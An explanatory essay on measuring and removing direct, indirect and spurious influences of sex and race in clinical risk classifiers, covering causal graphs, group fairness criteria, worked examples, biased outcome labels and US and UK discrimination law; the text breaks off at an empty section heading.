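# Reducing direct and indirect discrimination in risk classifiers with counterfactual and mediation-based methods, and what it costs in clinical accuracy

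## Protected attributes, risk scores and the two routes of discrimination

A risk classifier is a model that estimates each person's probability of an outcome, such as a disease or a missed loan payment. Its predictions can depend on protected attributes, which are characteristics, such as race or sex, whose influence on the predictions somebody wants to limit. Causal fairness methods trace how that influence reaches the predictions, measure it, and try to remove the part that people judge unfair.

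Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026), in *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data*, worked on a typical clinical case. They trained a classifier to predict heart attacks in patients who already had ischemic heart disease, a condition in which the heart muscle gets too little blood. The patients came from the records of a large urban medical center, which cover about 5.3 million people. Kashyap and colleagues chose sex as the protected attribute because women's heart attacks can begin with different symptoms from men's, which leads clinicians to diagnose them late or miss them. (The database has a single field for this, with the values male and female, and no note of how anyone filled it in.)

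Sex can affect the predictions of such a model by two routes. The influence is direct when the model takes sex as an input and gives a man and a woman with otherwise identical records different risks. It is indirect when sex affects the predictions through the rest of the record, because sex has already shaped the symptoms, tests, diagnoses and prescriptions recorded there. For example, a woman whose symptoms did not look to her doctor like heart trouble may have had fewer cardiac tests, and a model that relies on those tests will give her a different risk from an equally sick man, even if nobody enters her sex. Discrimination law similarly distinguishes between treating people differently because of an attribute and applying a neutral-looking rule that has unequal results.

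### Risk scores, thresholds and accuracy

The heart attack model outputs a number between 0 and 1. To act on it, a hospital needs a threshold. Only patients at or above the threshold get an intervention, such as a referral to a cardiologist.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should depend on the harm of each kind of mistake. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumor is malignant. A threshold of 10% means that surgeons will accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every malignant tumor they treat that way. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds ranging from 5%, equivalent to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, to 40%, equivalent to three for every two.

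Kashyap and colleagues instead chose the threshold that did best on sensitivity (the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the model does not flag) taken together. Van Calster and colleagues object to rules of this kind because they usually treat a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which is almost never true in medicine. The threshold also matters for fairness, because Kashyap and colleagues measure the influence of sex on the yes-or-no labels, not on the probabilities. A different threshold would give different labels and might change the size of that influence.

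Researchers usually judge the probabilities themselves on ranking accuracy and calibration. Ranking accuracy is the ability to give higher risks to the people who will have the outcome. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a model that predicts heart attacks, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who goes on to have one has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. ADNEX reached 0.91 in a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumor.

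Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the outcome. The AUROC cannot detect poor calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues give the extreme example of dividing every ADNEX probability by 100, which leaves the AUROC unchanged but puts even a woman who almost certainly has cancer far below the 10% threshold. Less extreme miscalibration also matters for fairness. If a heart attack model halved every woman's predicted risk, the AUROC among women would stay the same, but fewer of them would be referred to a cardiologist. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of the same guidance, therefore recommends reporting the AUROC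 with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the outcome.

Clinical statisticians call ranking accuracy "discrimination". Van Calster and colleagues use the term this way, and so does *Perioperative risk scores*, a review of tools that estimate the risks of surgery. In a medical paper, "good discrimination" means that the model separates sick patients from healthy ones. From here on, "discrimination" means only unequal treatment or its effects, and "ranking accuracy" refers to the statistical property.

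### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

To separate the two routes, we need to specify which variables may influence which. A causal graph does this with a point for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable may influence another. The heart attack case needs arrows from sex to the clinical record, from the record to the heart attack, and from sex directly to the heart attack. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2022) point out that leaving out an arrow is a strong assumption because it rules out an influence, whereas including one only allows for it.

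A structural causal model goes further and gives every variable an equation. In the heart attack case the equations have this form:

- record = f(sex, other characteristics, background factors)
- heart attack = g(sex, other characteristics, record, background factors)
- predicted risk = h(sex, other characteristics, record)

The background factors stand for everything about a person that the model leaves unobserved, such as genes, habits, or which doctor was on duty. Unlike the other equations, the one for the predicted risk is known exactly, because developers fitted it, but nobody knows the equation for the record, which sums up biology, patients' behavior and clinicians' conduct. Direct influence on a prediction is therefore fairly easy to test, and indirect influence is hard.

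An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value. Setting sex to "male" for everyone, and letting the record and the outcome follow from their own equations, gives the rate of heart attacks that would result if everyone were male. This is not the same as the rate among the men in the database. Carey and Wu (2022) stress in *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* that an association in the data can arise because a third variable has ties to both sex and heart attacks, and that an intervention cuts those ties.

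A counterfactual poses the same kind of question for one person. For a particular woman, the analyst keeps her background factors fixed, changes her sex in the equations, and works through them in order. The equation for the record gives the record she would have had as a man, and the equation for the predicted risk then gives the risk the classifier would have assigned to that record. Nobody can observe both versions of her. Plecko and Bareinboim cite a theorem that data on what actually happened almost never determine the counterfactual answer, however many patients the data cover. The analyst therefore has to supply assumptions, usually as a causal graph.

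People sometimes mistake a simpler test for a counterfactual. An analyst flips the sex field for every patient, leaves all the other data alone, reruns the classifier and averages the changes in its decisions. *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape* (Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues, 2022) recommends this for checking whether a model uses the attribute explicitly, and it works well for that. But it doesn't detect discrimination through the indirect route, because the rest of each patient's record, including which tests doctors ordered, stays the same.

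### Mediators, confounders and the standard fairness model

A mediator is a variable that the protected attribute influences and that in turn influences the outcome or prediction. The clinical record is the mediator in the heart attack case. A confounder also influences the outcome or prediction and is associated with the attribute, but the attribute does not cause it.

Whether a variable is a mediator or a confounder depends on the direction of the causal arrows, which the data table doesn't show. Carey and Wu illustrate this with disease severity, treatment and survival. If doctors choose the treatment based on severity, treatment is a mediator between severity and survival. If the treatment came earlier and affected both severity and survival, it is a confounder.

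Drawing every causal arrow among hundreds of medical variables is unrealistic, so Plecko and Bareinboim proposed a template called the standard fairness model. The analyst only has to sort the variables into four groups: the attribute (X), the confounders (Z), the mediators (W) and the outcome (Y). One of the cases they apply it to is a score that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether people on parole would reoffend.

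| Group | Heart attack model | Reoffending score |
|---|---|---|
| Protected attribute (X) | Sex | Race |
| Confounders (Z) | Race; days per year with a visit, diagnosis or procedure | Age, gender |
| Mediators (W) | The clinical record | Juvenile offenses, prior offenses, degree of the charge |
| Outcome (Y) | Heart attack | New offense within two years |

Within each group, the arrows can run in any direction, so nobody has to decide whether a test led to a prescription or the other way around. This makes the template practical for medical data. Kashyap and colleagues rely on this when they use a neural network to compress each patient's history into 768 numbers, which have no individual meaning, and put all of them into W.

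The template still requires assumptions, some of which are doubtful. It allows an unexplained association between the attribute and the confounders, but otherwise no hidden factor may influence two groups of variables. An unrecorded smoking habit that affected both a patient's test results and the chance of a heart attack would violate this assumption.

The division of variables into confounders and mediators is also open to dispute. Kashyap and colleagues treat healthcare use as a confounder because they see it as a proxy for social conditions such as access to care and trust in doctors. But being a woman may itself change how often a person sees a doctor, and they cite a study of gender disparities in the use of care. The data alone do not settle whether sex has this effect. If it does, healthcare use is a mediator, and the analysis counts part of the indirect effect of sex as confounding.

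Once the variables have their places, the difference between men's and women's predictions has three possible sources:

- Direct influence is the change in a woman's predicted risk when the classifier receives "male" instead of "female" while her record stays as it is.
- Indirect influence is the change when the classifier still receives "female" but her record becomes the one she would have had as a man.
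- Spurious influence is the part of the gap that sex does not cause. If the men in the database happen to see doctors more often than the women do, and frequent visits raise the predicted risk, then men's average risk will be higher for that reason alone. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) describes it as running along back-door paths, which begin with an arrow into the attribute instead of one out of it.

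The same questions apply to the outcome in the data. Kashyap and colleagues ask them about both the diagnoses clinicians recorded and the classifier's predictions, to see whether the classifier has copied an existing influence of sex or added to it.

### Criteria that compare groups

Most work on fairness does without any of this. It compares rates between groups, and two criteria come up constantly. Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group:

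P(flagged | woman) = P(flagged | man)

Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, makes the comparison separately among people who have the outcome and people who do not:

P(flagged | woman, Y = y) = P(flagged | man, Y = y), for y = 1 and y = 0

When y = 1, the equation requires equal true positive rates, so the classifier must catch the same share of heart attacks in women as in men. When y = 0, it requires equal false positive rates.

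Hardt and colleagues had good reason to prefer equalized odds to demographic parity. If men in the cohort really have more heart attacks, a classifier that predicted every one correctly would flag more men than women and so violate demographic parity. A hospital could also satisfy demographic parity by flagging the right men and then picking women at random until the percentages matched. A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds. However, equalized odds is measured against the recorded outcome, which may be wrong. Where doctors have missed women's heart attacks, the database lists those women as healthy, and a classifier can miss them too and still satisfy equalized odds. Causal measures that rely on the same recorded outcome have the same problem.

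The greater limitation is that neither criterion identifies what caused a gap. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* compared error rates in models for heart failure and found that the models missed significantly more cases among women in 13 of 16 experiments, by about 3 to 18 percentage points. The gap could come from a model's use of the sex field, from differences in how the disease appears in women's records, or from other differences between the men and women in the data, and each would require a different remedy.

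Plecko and Bareinboim show, with 1970s admissions figures from the University of California, Berkeley, that you cannot tell whether a university considers gender from applicants' genders and results alone. In the data they use, men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. In their account of the process, the university ignores gender. Science departments admit 80% of applicants and arts departments 10%, and 70% of men apply to science against 50% of women, so the university admits 59% of men and 45% of women. In a rival account, which they imagine a plaintiff presenting in court, the choice of department has no effect and the university adds 14 percentage points to a man's chance of admission. If the women's rate in this account is also 45%, the men's rate is again 59%.

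Records of which department each applicant chose can help, if no unrecorded factor influences both that choice and the admission decision. They helped in the historical case, for which *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives pooled admission rates of 44% for men and 35% for women. The paper reports that the choice of department explained the whole difference, and that the direct effect slightly favored women.

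Hardt and colleagues proved a general version of this for every criterion that depends only on the joint distribution of the prediction, the attribute and the outcome, including their own. They call such criteria oblivious. Some situations have different underlying dependencies, and people might well judge them differently, but no oblivious test can tell them apart. Hardt and colleagues still chose to work with oblivious criteria, for reasons that deserve some weight. An outsider often has only the scores to go on, and any deeper test requires subjective readings of the variables or causal assumptions about them. The uncertain role of healthcare use in the heart attack model is an example of what they wanted to avoid.

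Closing the gap between groups does not solve the problem either, because direct and indirect influences can have opposite signs and cancel out. A classifier can then give men and women equal average risks while still penalizing one sex directly. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that training a classifier to satisfy demographic parity is almost never enough to control the causal influences.

### Where the methods came from

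The separation of direct from indirect effects began in epidemiology. In 1992, James Robins and Sander Greenland formalized questions such as how much of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks does not act through high blood pressure. They called this portion the pure direct effect, as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts. Judea Pearl adopted the definition in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) and renamed it the natural direct effect.

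Researchers brought these ideas to classifiers between 2017 and 2019. In 2017, Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva proposed counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction be the same as it would have been if their protected attribute, and everything that follows from it, had been different. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) gave an early overview. In the same year, Zhang and Bareinboim split an observed gap between groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts, and in 2019 Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser published a way to learn decision rules that block chosen pathways. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) brought this work to medicine and described such tools as under-explored there. They remain uncommon in the field. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024), a review of the clinical literature, found group criteria in 248 studies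 (91.2%) and counterfactual ones in five.

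## Choosing which influences of the attribute to remove

Before changing a classifier, developers have to decide which influences of the protected attribute they object to. They can remove only the direct effect, so that a man and a woman with the same record get the same predicted risk. They can remove the whole causal effect, so that no consequence of a patient's sex changes her predicted risk. Or they can remove the effect along selected pathways only.

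Plecko and Bareinboim treat removing the direct effect as the minimum that fairness requires and removing the whole effect as the maximum, with the right point in between depending on the application. In medicine, both extremes cause problems. A classifier with no direct effect can still pass on everything that doctors' past conduct has put into the record. Removing the whole effect would mean doing without most of the record because, as Kashyap and colleagues point out, race or sex may have influenced most clinical variables. The choice is therefore usually about which particular pathways to remove, based on what each consists of.

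### Disease, diagnosis and access to care

Systemic lupus erythematosus (lupus), in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues, is much more common in women. Kashyap and colleagues cite studies in which men made up 4 to 22% of diagnosed patients. Much of this difference is biological, which is a reason to leave the direct effect unchanged, because a classifier that ignored the difference would underestimate women's risk and overestimate men's. Kashyap and colleagues still chose to reduce the direct effect, partly because in an experiment they cite, clinicians who read otherwise identical symptom profiles were less likely to diagnose lupus when the patient was a man.

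The choice to remove the direct effect of sex is debatable. This effect covers every influence of sex on the diagnosis that does not pass through the recorded variables, so removing it removes the influence of unrecorded biology as well as doctors' reluctance to diagnose lupus in men. Developers who want to remove only the reluctance need a variable that captures the biology, or an outcome label that does not depend on whether a doctor suspected lupus.

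The case for removing the direct effect is stronger for schizophrenia. Clinicians overdiagnose it in Black Americans because they interpret mood symptoms differently in Black patients, and Kashyap and colleagues mention no biological difference that would justify a direct effect of race. Their classifier also depended on race several times more strongly than the recorded diagnoses did. Even so, the direct effect may not contain all of the bias, because every patient in this cohort had already been diagnosed with psychosis. If a clinician misread a Black patient's depression as psychosis, that error is in the patient's record and is the reason the patient is in the cohort. Removing the direct effect would not correct the record or the selection of patients.

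Whether to remove the influence of access to care is harder to decide. A hospital's database records only what happens at visits, so someone who rarely sees a doctor has few diagnoses and can look healthy. If the classifier gives such people low risks, and the hospital uses the risks to offer extra care, people who already have poor access will be less likely to be offered it. But late treatment makes people sicker, so poor access can also be a genuine risk factor. A count of visits reflects both the missing diagnoses and the added risk. Because Kashyap and colleagues treat visits as a confounder, this influence appears in the spurious effect, and developers who remove only the direct and indirect effects will leave it in place. Kashyap and colleagues targeted the spurious effect in only one of their four classifiers, the one for schizophrenia, and only as a secondary aim.

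Kashyap and colleagues' fourth classifier predicts type 2 diabetes, which is more common among Black Americans, probably because of socioeconomic disadvantage. Several older risk scores underestimate Black patients' risk, probably because they leave out social and economic conditions. The researchers chose to reduce both the direct and the indirect effect of race, and they interpret the direct effect in the data as overdiagnosis of Black patients. But they describe the studies they cite as showing higher prevalence, not overdiagnosis. If race carries information about poverty that the record lacks, removing its direct effect could bring back the underestimation they criticize in the older scores.

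The researchers chose which effects to remove by comparing the size of each effect in the recorded diagnoses with its size in the trained classifier, then looking for an explanation in the medical literature. For heart attacks, only the indirect effect of sex was clearly present in the diagnoses, but the classifier showed large direct and indirect effects, so they targeted both. An influence that appears only in the classifier is hard to defend as medical fact. The comparison can mislead, though, because a threshold that balances sensitivity and specificity usually flags far more people than will have a rare outcome, which alone can enlarge the differences between groups.

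### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus and colleagues introduced terms for sorting pathways in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017). A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences in a way that people accept as nondiscriminatory. In the Berkeley admissions case, someone who thinks a university may fairly admit different shares of applicants to different departments would call the choice of department resolving. A proxy is a variable that the attribute influences and that people reject as a basis for the decision. The review *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) gives the example of whether someone plays the game Candy Crush, which helps a model only because it is evidence of the person's sex.

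The two labels lead to two criteria with opposite defaults:

- A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if any causal pathway from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. Every pathway is suspect until somebody defends it.
- A prediction shows proxy discrimination if a causal pathway from the attribute reaches it through a proxy. Every pathway is acceptable until somebody objects to a variable on it.

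The default matters a great deal because there are hundreds of clinical variables, and nobody has examined most of them for this purpose. The first criterion treats unexamined variables as a problem, while the second allows them. Neither label suits the 768 numbers in Kashyap and colleagues' compressed histories, because the numbers have no individual meaning.

Kilbertus and colleagues also worked out what it takes to remove unresolved discrimination when all the relationships are linear. Their example is abstract, but it transfers easily to lupus. Let X be sex (1 for men, 0 for women). Let E be the level of an antibody, which the developers accept as a resolving variable. Let F be the number of visits to a specialist, which depends on the antibody level and also directly on sex, because doctors refer fewer men. Then:

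- E = aX + background factors
- F = bX + cE + background factors
- score = λ_E E + λ_F F

If we hold the antibody level fixed, sex can still influence the score through the number of visits, by an amount λ_F × b. When the score does not include sex, the only way to remove this influence is to set λ_F to zero, which means ignoring visits. This also discards the part of visits that depends on the antibody level, the term cE, which the developers had accepted.

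If the score may include sex, as a term λ_X X, the developers can keep the visits and set λ_X = −λ_F × b. Suppose that men have two fewer visits than women with the same antibody level, so b = −2, and that each visit adds half a point to the score, so λ_F = 0.5. Men then score one point lower because doctors refer them less often, and setting λ_X = 1 adds the point back. Developers can make a similar correction for a proxy. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) explains that they can enter the proxy as a separate input and use it to cancel the influence it has through other features.

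The corrected score gives a man one point more than a woman with an identical record. This is a direct effect of sex, which the developers added to cancel an indirect one. Removing the direct effect therefore does not always help to remove the others, and a rule that forbids all direct effects also forbids this correction.

### Business necessity and discrimination law

In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice has unequal results. Plecko and Bareinboim match disparate treatment to the attribute's direct effect, and the most extreme form of disparate impact to any effect of the attribute. The actual law is less extreme, because an organization can defend a practice with unequal results by showing business necessity, meaning that the practice is relevant to the work.

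In causal terms, business necessity is a list of mediators through which the attribute is allowed to influence the decision. It works much like a list of resolving variables, but it also raises the question of who is responsible. Plecko and Bareinboim remark that if women avoid certain departments, society may be to blame without the university itself having discriminated. A hospital could similarly defend using a blood test that predicts heart attacks. It would have more trouble defending the use of the number of past referrals to a cardiologist if its own doctors had referred too few women.

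Kashyap and colleagues do not want to excuse any pathway in this way. They leave some pathways alone only because removing every one may reduce accuracy too much. Developers should record whether they kept a pathway because it is medically justified or because removing it would have reduced accuracy too much. The first kind needs no further work, but the second is still unfair, and a better method might remove it later.

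European law has a similar pair of concepts, set out in the EU's Race Equality Directive (2000) and the UK's Equality Act 2010. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination is using a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. This exception serves the same purpose as business necessity in US law. Direct discrimination because of race or sex generally has no such defense.

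The legal categories do not match the causal ones exactly. Disparate treatment in US law usually depends on intent. If a developer deliberately picked a variable such as zip code to keep Black patients out of a program, that would be disparate treatment, even though race has no direct effect on the classifier's output. Race can also have a direct effect on a fitted model's output that nobody intended.

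An effect that is indirect on a causal graph can count as direct discrimination in law, as in the UK case of *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). The council let people of pensionable age swim for free, which at the time meant women from 60 and men from 65. On a causal graph, sex influences the price through pensionable age. The House of Lords ruled that the council had discriminated directly, because its criterion was itself based on sex. A classifier that relied on an equally exact stand-in for sex might fall under the same reasoning.

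Spurious influence can matter in law too. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older candidates and candidates from ethnic minorities had passed a civil service test at lower rates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that people who claim indirect discrimination need to show only that a rule disadvantages their group, not why it does. A causal analysis that attributed the whole gap to confounders would therefore not settle such a claim, although it might help the employer justify the test.

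### The US rule on clinical tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied this prohibition to risk classifiers and other tools through a new regulation, 45 CFR 92.210. It bars hospitals and other covered organizations from discriminating "through the use of patient care decision support tools" (reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*).

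The federal regulation *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) defines a patient care decision support tool as any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. According to the law firm McDermott's guide, *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, this includes tools for assessing health, recommending care and determining eligibility, but not tools for scheduling, staffing or medical coding.

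The regulation also imposes two duties, which took effect in May 2025. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), an organization must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex or another protected attribute, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* notes that HHS declined to prescribe particular steps, and the regulation does not specify which pathways a hospital should remove. Because the duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, a classifier without a race field could fall outside the duty even if race has a large indirect effect on its predictions, though the general ban would still apply.

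A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but only where they expanded the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (June 2026) confirmed that the other provisions, including 92.210, remain in force.

Federal policy on disparate impact has changed much more. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed the government to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs, and agencies had long read it to cover unintended effects. The Department of Justice (2025) removed this reading from its regulations in December 2025. HR Dive reported that the Labor Department did the same in July 2026. On July 23, 2026, HHS announced that it was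 ending disparate-impact liability under Title VI immediately, although it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI*, an opinion piece, argues that the Justice Department's rule misrepresents the law and could have profound effects on health policy.

LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, points out in *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) that the HHS change applies only to Title VI. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already barred private citizens from suing over disparate impact under that law, so people with such complaints about race now have almost no recourse under it.

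The change may also weaken Section 1557. According to eCFR, the Section 1557 rules require organizations to comply with specific prohibitions in the Title VI regulations, which no longer cover unintended effects. But under the same rules, these specific prohibitions do not limit the general ban on discrimination. It's therefore unclear whether a classifier that unintentionally disadvantages Black patients still violates Section 1557. The Title VI change does not extend to sex.

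HHS also deleted a provision that let funding recipients give special consideration to race to make their programs more widely available to underserved groups, and criticized the old rules for encouraging "racial balancing". A hospital that uses the correction Kilbertus and colleagues described, adding a race term to a score to cancel an unfair indirect influence, gives patients with the same record different scores because of their race. It should therefore expect a legal challenge. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) offers criteria for keeping race or ancestry as a model variable, for health systems that have to set their own policy as federal requirements narrow.

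### When the outcome label is biased

The choice of pathways matters only if the classifier predicts the right outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for a program of extra care. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's health care costs for the coming year, which health systems used as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

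The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they have poorer access to care. At the score that led to automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that giving equally sick patients an equal chance of enrollment would have raised the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

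A pathway constraint limits how race influences the predicted cost, but the classifier still predicts cost. Suppose Black patients have five chronic conditions on average and White patients four, and that hospitals spend $1,600 per condition on Black patients and $2,000 on White patients. The average cost is then $8,000 in both groups. A classifier that satisfied the strictest constraint would give both groups the same average score, even though the Black patients need more care.

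Developers could try to remove only the pathway that runs from race through access to spending. This would require separating spending that reflects illness from spending that reflects access, which takes a good measure of illness. If they had one, they could predict illness directly. Removing the pathway would also not help a White patient whose costs are low because he lives far from a hospital. The better remedy is to change the label. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict the number of active chronic conditions instead of cost, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group rose from about 14% to 27%.

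Diagnoses are also imperfect labels. Kashyap and colleagues required at least three years of records for their schizophrenia cohort because an outside validation had found that this raised the share of correctly identified cases from 69% to 77%, which still leaves almost a quarter wrong. If these errors fall mainly on Black patients, as the research on overdiagnosis suggests, even a classifier that predicted every label perfectly would repeat them.

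### Whether race and sex can be causes

Some critics reject the causal approach entirely because they think nobody can change a person's race or sex while holding everything else fixed. Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019), a legal scholar, argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* that counterfactual methods treat race like a drug that an experimenter can give to one person and withhold from another. In her view, race is a social category made up of things like where people live, how institutions treat them and what others infer from their appearance. An analyst who controls for all of these to isolate the effect of race therefore removes most of what we mean by race.

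Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) apply this argument to causal graphs in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* In a structural causal model, an analyst must be able to change one equation without changing the others. They argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a given society, not separate variables that sex causes. If the fields that women enter are part of what sex means socially, it is incoherent to change an applicant's sex while keeping her department fixed. More data would not help, because the effect being estimated has no clear meaning.

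Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, are less sweeping and want anyone who uses such counterfactuals to specify what they take race or sex to be and which imagined world they are comparing with ours. In a heart attack model, "if she had been a man" could mean that she had been born male, with a man's body and upbringing, or that the doctor on duty had perceived her as a man. Her medical record and the effect of sex would differ between the two cases.

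The direct effect on a classifier's prediction is well defined despite these objections, because anyone with access to the classifier can measure it by changing an input field. Critics can still dispute whether the result should be called an "effect of sex". Their objection is much stronger against indirect effects and against any effect on the recorded outcome.

There are two main replies for those cases. The first is to treat perceived race or sex as the cause, as the lupus experiment did by having clinicians read the same symptoms with a different sex attached. This shows how clinicians use the information, without any claim about what the patient would have been like as a woman. However, it covers only a single decision, so it leaves out any effects that build up over a lifetime. Kohler-Hausmann would add that calling the clinicians' response discrimination still requires a theory of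 what sex means and why acting on it is wrong.

The second reply is to intervene on the mediators instead of on race. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Race in Regressions Adjusting for Confounding and Mediating Variables*, suggest asking how much of a racial gap in health would remain if Black people had the same distribution of, say, childhood socioeconomic status as White people. This doesn't require imagining a change in anyone's race, and the answer is relevant to policy because governments can act on childhood poverty. However, the answer depends on having measured the common causes of poverty and ill health.

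I find the second reply the more useful one for indirect effects.

It replaces a dispute about what race is with a decision developers have to make anyway, about which group differences a classifier should not pass on.

### Matching the target to the source of the influence

| Source of the influence | Example | What to remove | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians interpret the same symptoms differently | Race and schizophrenia | Direct effect | Whether earlier diagnoses, or entry to the cohort, contain the same bias |
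| The attribute changes the risk of disease | Sex and lupus | Only the part that comes from clinicians' reluctance to diagnose | Whether any variable captures the biology separately |
| The disease looks different in each group | Sex and heart attacks | Direct and indirect effects | Whether the classifier has enlarged the effects found in the diagnoses |
| Groups differ in access to care | Visits per year | The influence of visit counts, which may appear as a spurious effect | Whether poor access also makes people sicker |
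| The record leaves out social causes of disease | Race and diabetes | Nothing until social conditions are in the data | Whether the classifier already underestimates one group's risk |
| The label measures the wrong thing | Cost in place of need | No pathway; replace the label | Whether a more direct measure of health is available |

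## Measuring direct, indirect and spurious effects

Before developers remove an influence of the protected attribute, they need to know how large it is. They measure it as a difference between average risks, some of which are for hypothetical populations, such as one in which everyone is male but has the medical records they would have had as a woman.

### The three effects as formulas

In the heart attack case, let X be 0 for women and 1 for men, W the clinical record, and Y whether the person has a heart attack. W(0) is the record a person would have as a woman, and W(1) the record the same person would have as a man. Y(1, W(0)) is the outcome if sex has the direct influence it has for a man but the record is W(0). Plecko and Bareinboim call this a nested counterfactual, because X takes one value for Y and another for W.

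With E for an average, the three effects are:

- natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y(1, W(0))] − E[Y(0, W(0))]
- natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y(1, W(1))] − E[Y(1, W(0))]
- spurious effect: SE = (E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y(1, W(1))]) − (E[Y | X = 0] − E[Y(0, W(0))])

The direct effect switches only the direct influence of sex from female to male, while everyone keeps the record they would have had as a woman. Pearl's hiring example in *Direct and Indirect Effects* starts with men, so the effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated their applications as though they came from women. He took the idea from a US court, which asked in 1996 whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race or sex had been different "and everything else had been the same".

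For the indirect effect, the direct influence stays male while the record changes from the woman's version to the man's. Pearl gives this effect a practical meaning too. If the law forbids employers to ask about gender, and they have no other sign of it, any remaining preference is due to the indirect effect.

To calculate the spurious effect, we compare the rates in real groups with the rates in hypothetical ones. E[Y | X = 1] is the heart attack rate among actual men, and E[Y(1, W(1))] is the rate if the whole population were male. Suppose sex has no causal effect, but 3% of frequent visitors to the hospital have a heart attack and 1% of other patients do. If 60% of men and 40% of women are frequent visitors, the rate is 2.2% among men and 1.8% among women. If half the population is male, the hypothetical rate is 2% whether everyone is made male or female. The actual rate is 0.2 percentage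 points above this for men and 0.2 below it for women, so the spurious effect is 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4 percentage points, which is the whole gap between them.

Adding the three formulas cancels the counterfactual terms and leaves E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0], the observed gap between men and women. The direct and indirect effects alone add up to the total causal effect.

The effects are "natural" because each person's record takes the value it would have had for that person. A controlled direct effect instead fixes the mediator at one value for everyone, such as two cardiac tests per patient. It suits a policy that would impose that value, but it has no indirect counterpart because fixing the mediators at any value cannot remove the direct influence.

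### A linear example

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, use a linear model that is small enough to solve by hand. With numbers filled in, it is:

- X = 0 or 1 with equal probability
- W = X + noise
- Y = X + 2W + noise

The two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Y can be any continuous measure, such as a severity score, and there are no confounders. The three averages we need are:

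- E[Y(0, W(0))] = 0 + 2 × 0 = 0
- E[Y(1, W(0))] = 1 + 2 × 0 = 1
- E[Y(1, W(1))] = 1 + 2 × 1 = 3

The direct effect is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, the indirect effect 3 − 1 = 2, and the total effect 3. The observed gap is also 3, because without confounders there is no spurious effect.

When the direct effect varies between people, the average can hide it. Plecko and Bareinboim describe a company where young men are 20 percentage points more likely to be hired than equally qualified young women, while older men are 20 points less likely to be hired than equally qualified older women. If half the applicants are young, the natural direct effect is zero, although the company discriminates by gender in every decision. So while a nonzero effect is evidence of direct influence, finding none does not rule it out, and it is worth calculating the effects separately for groups such as age bands.

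### Papers disagree about the sign of the indirect effect

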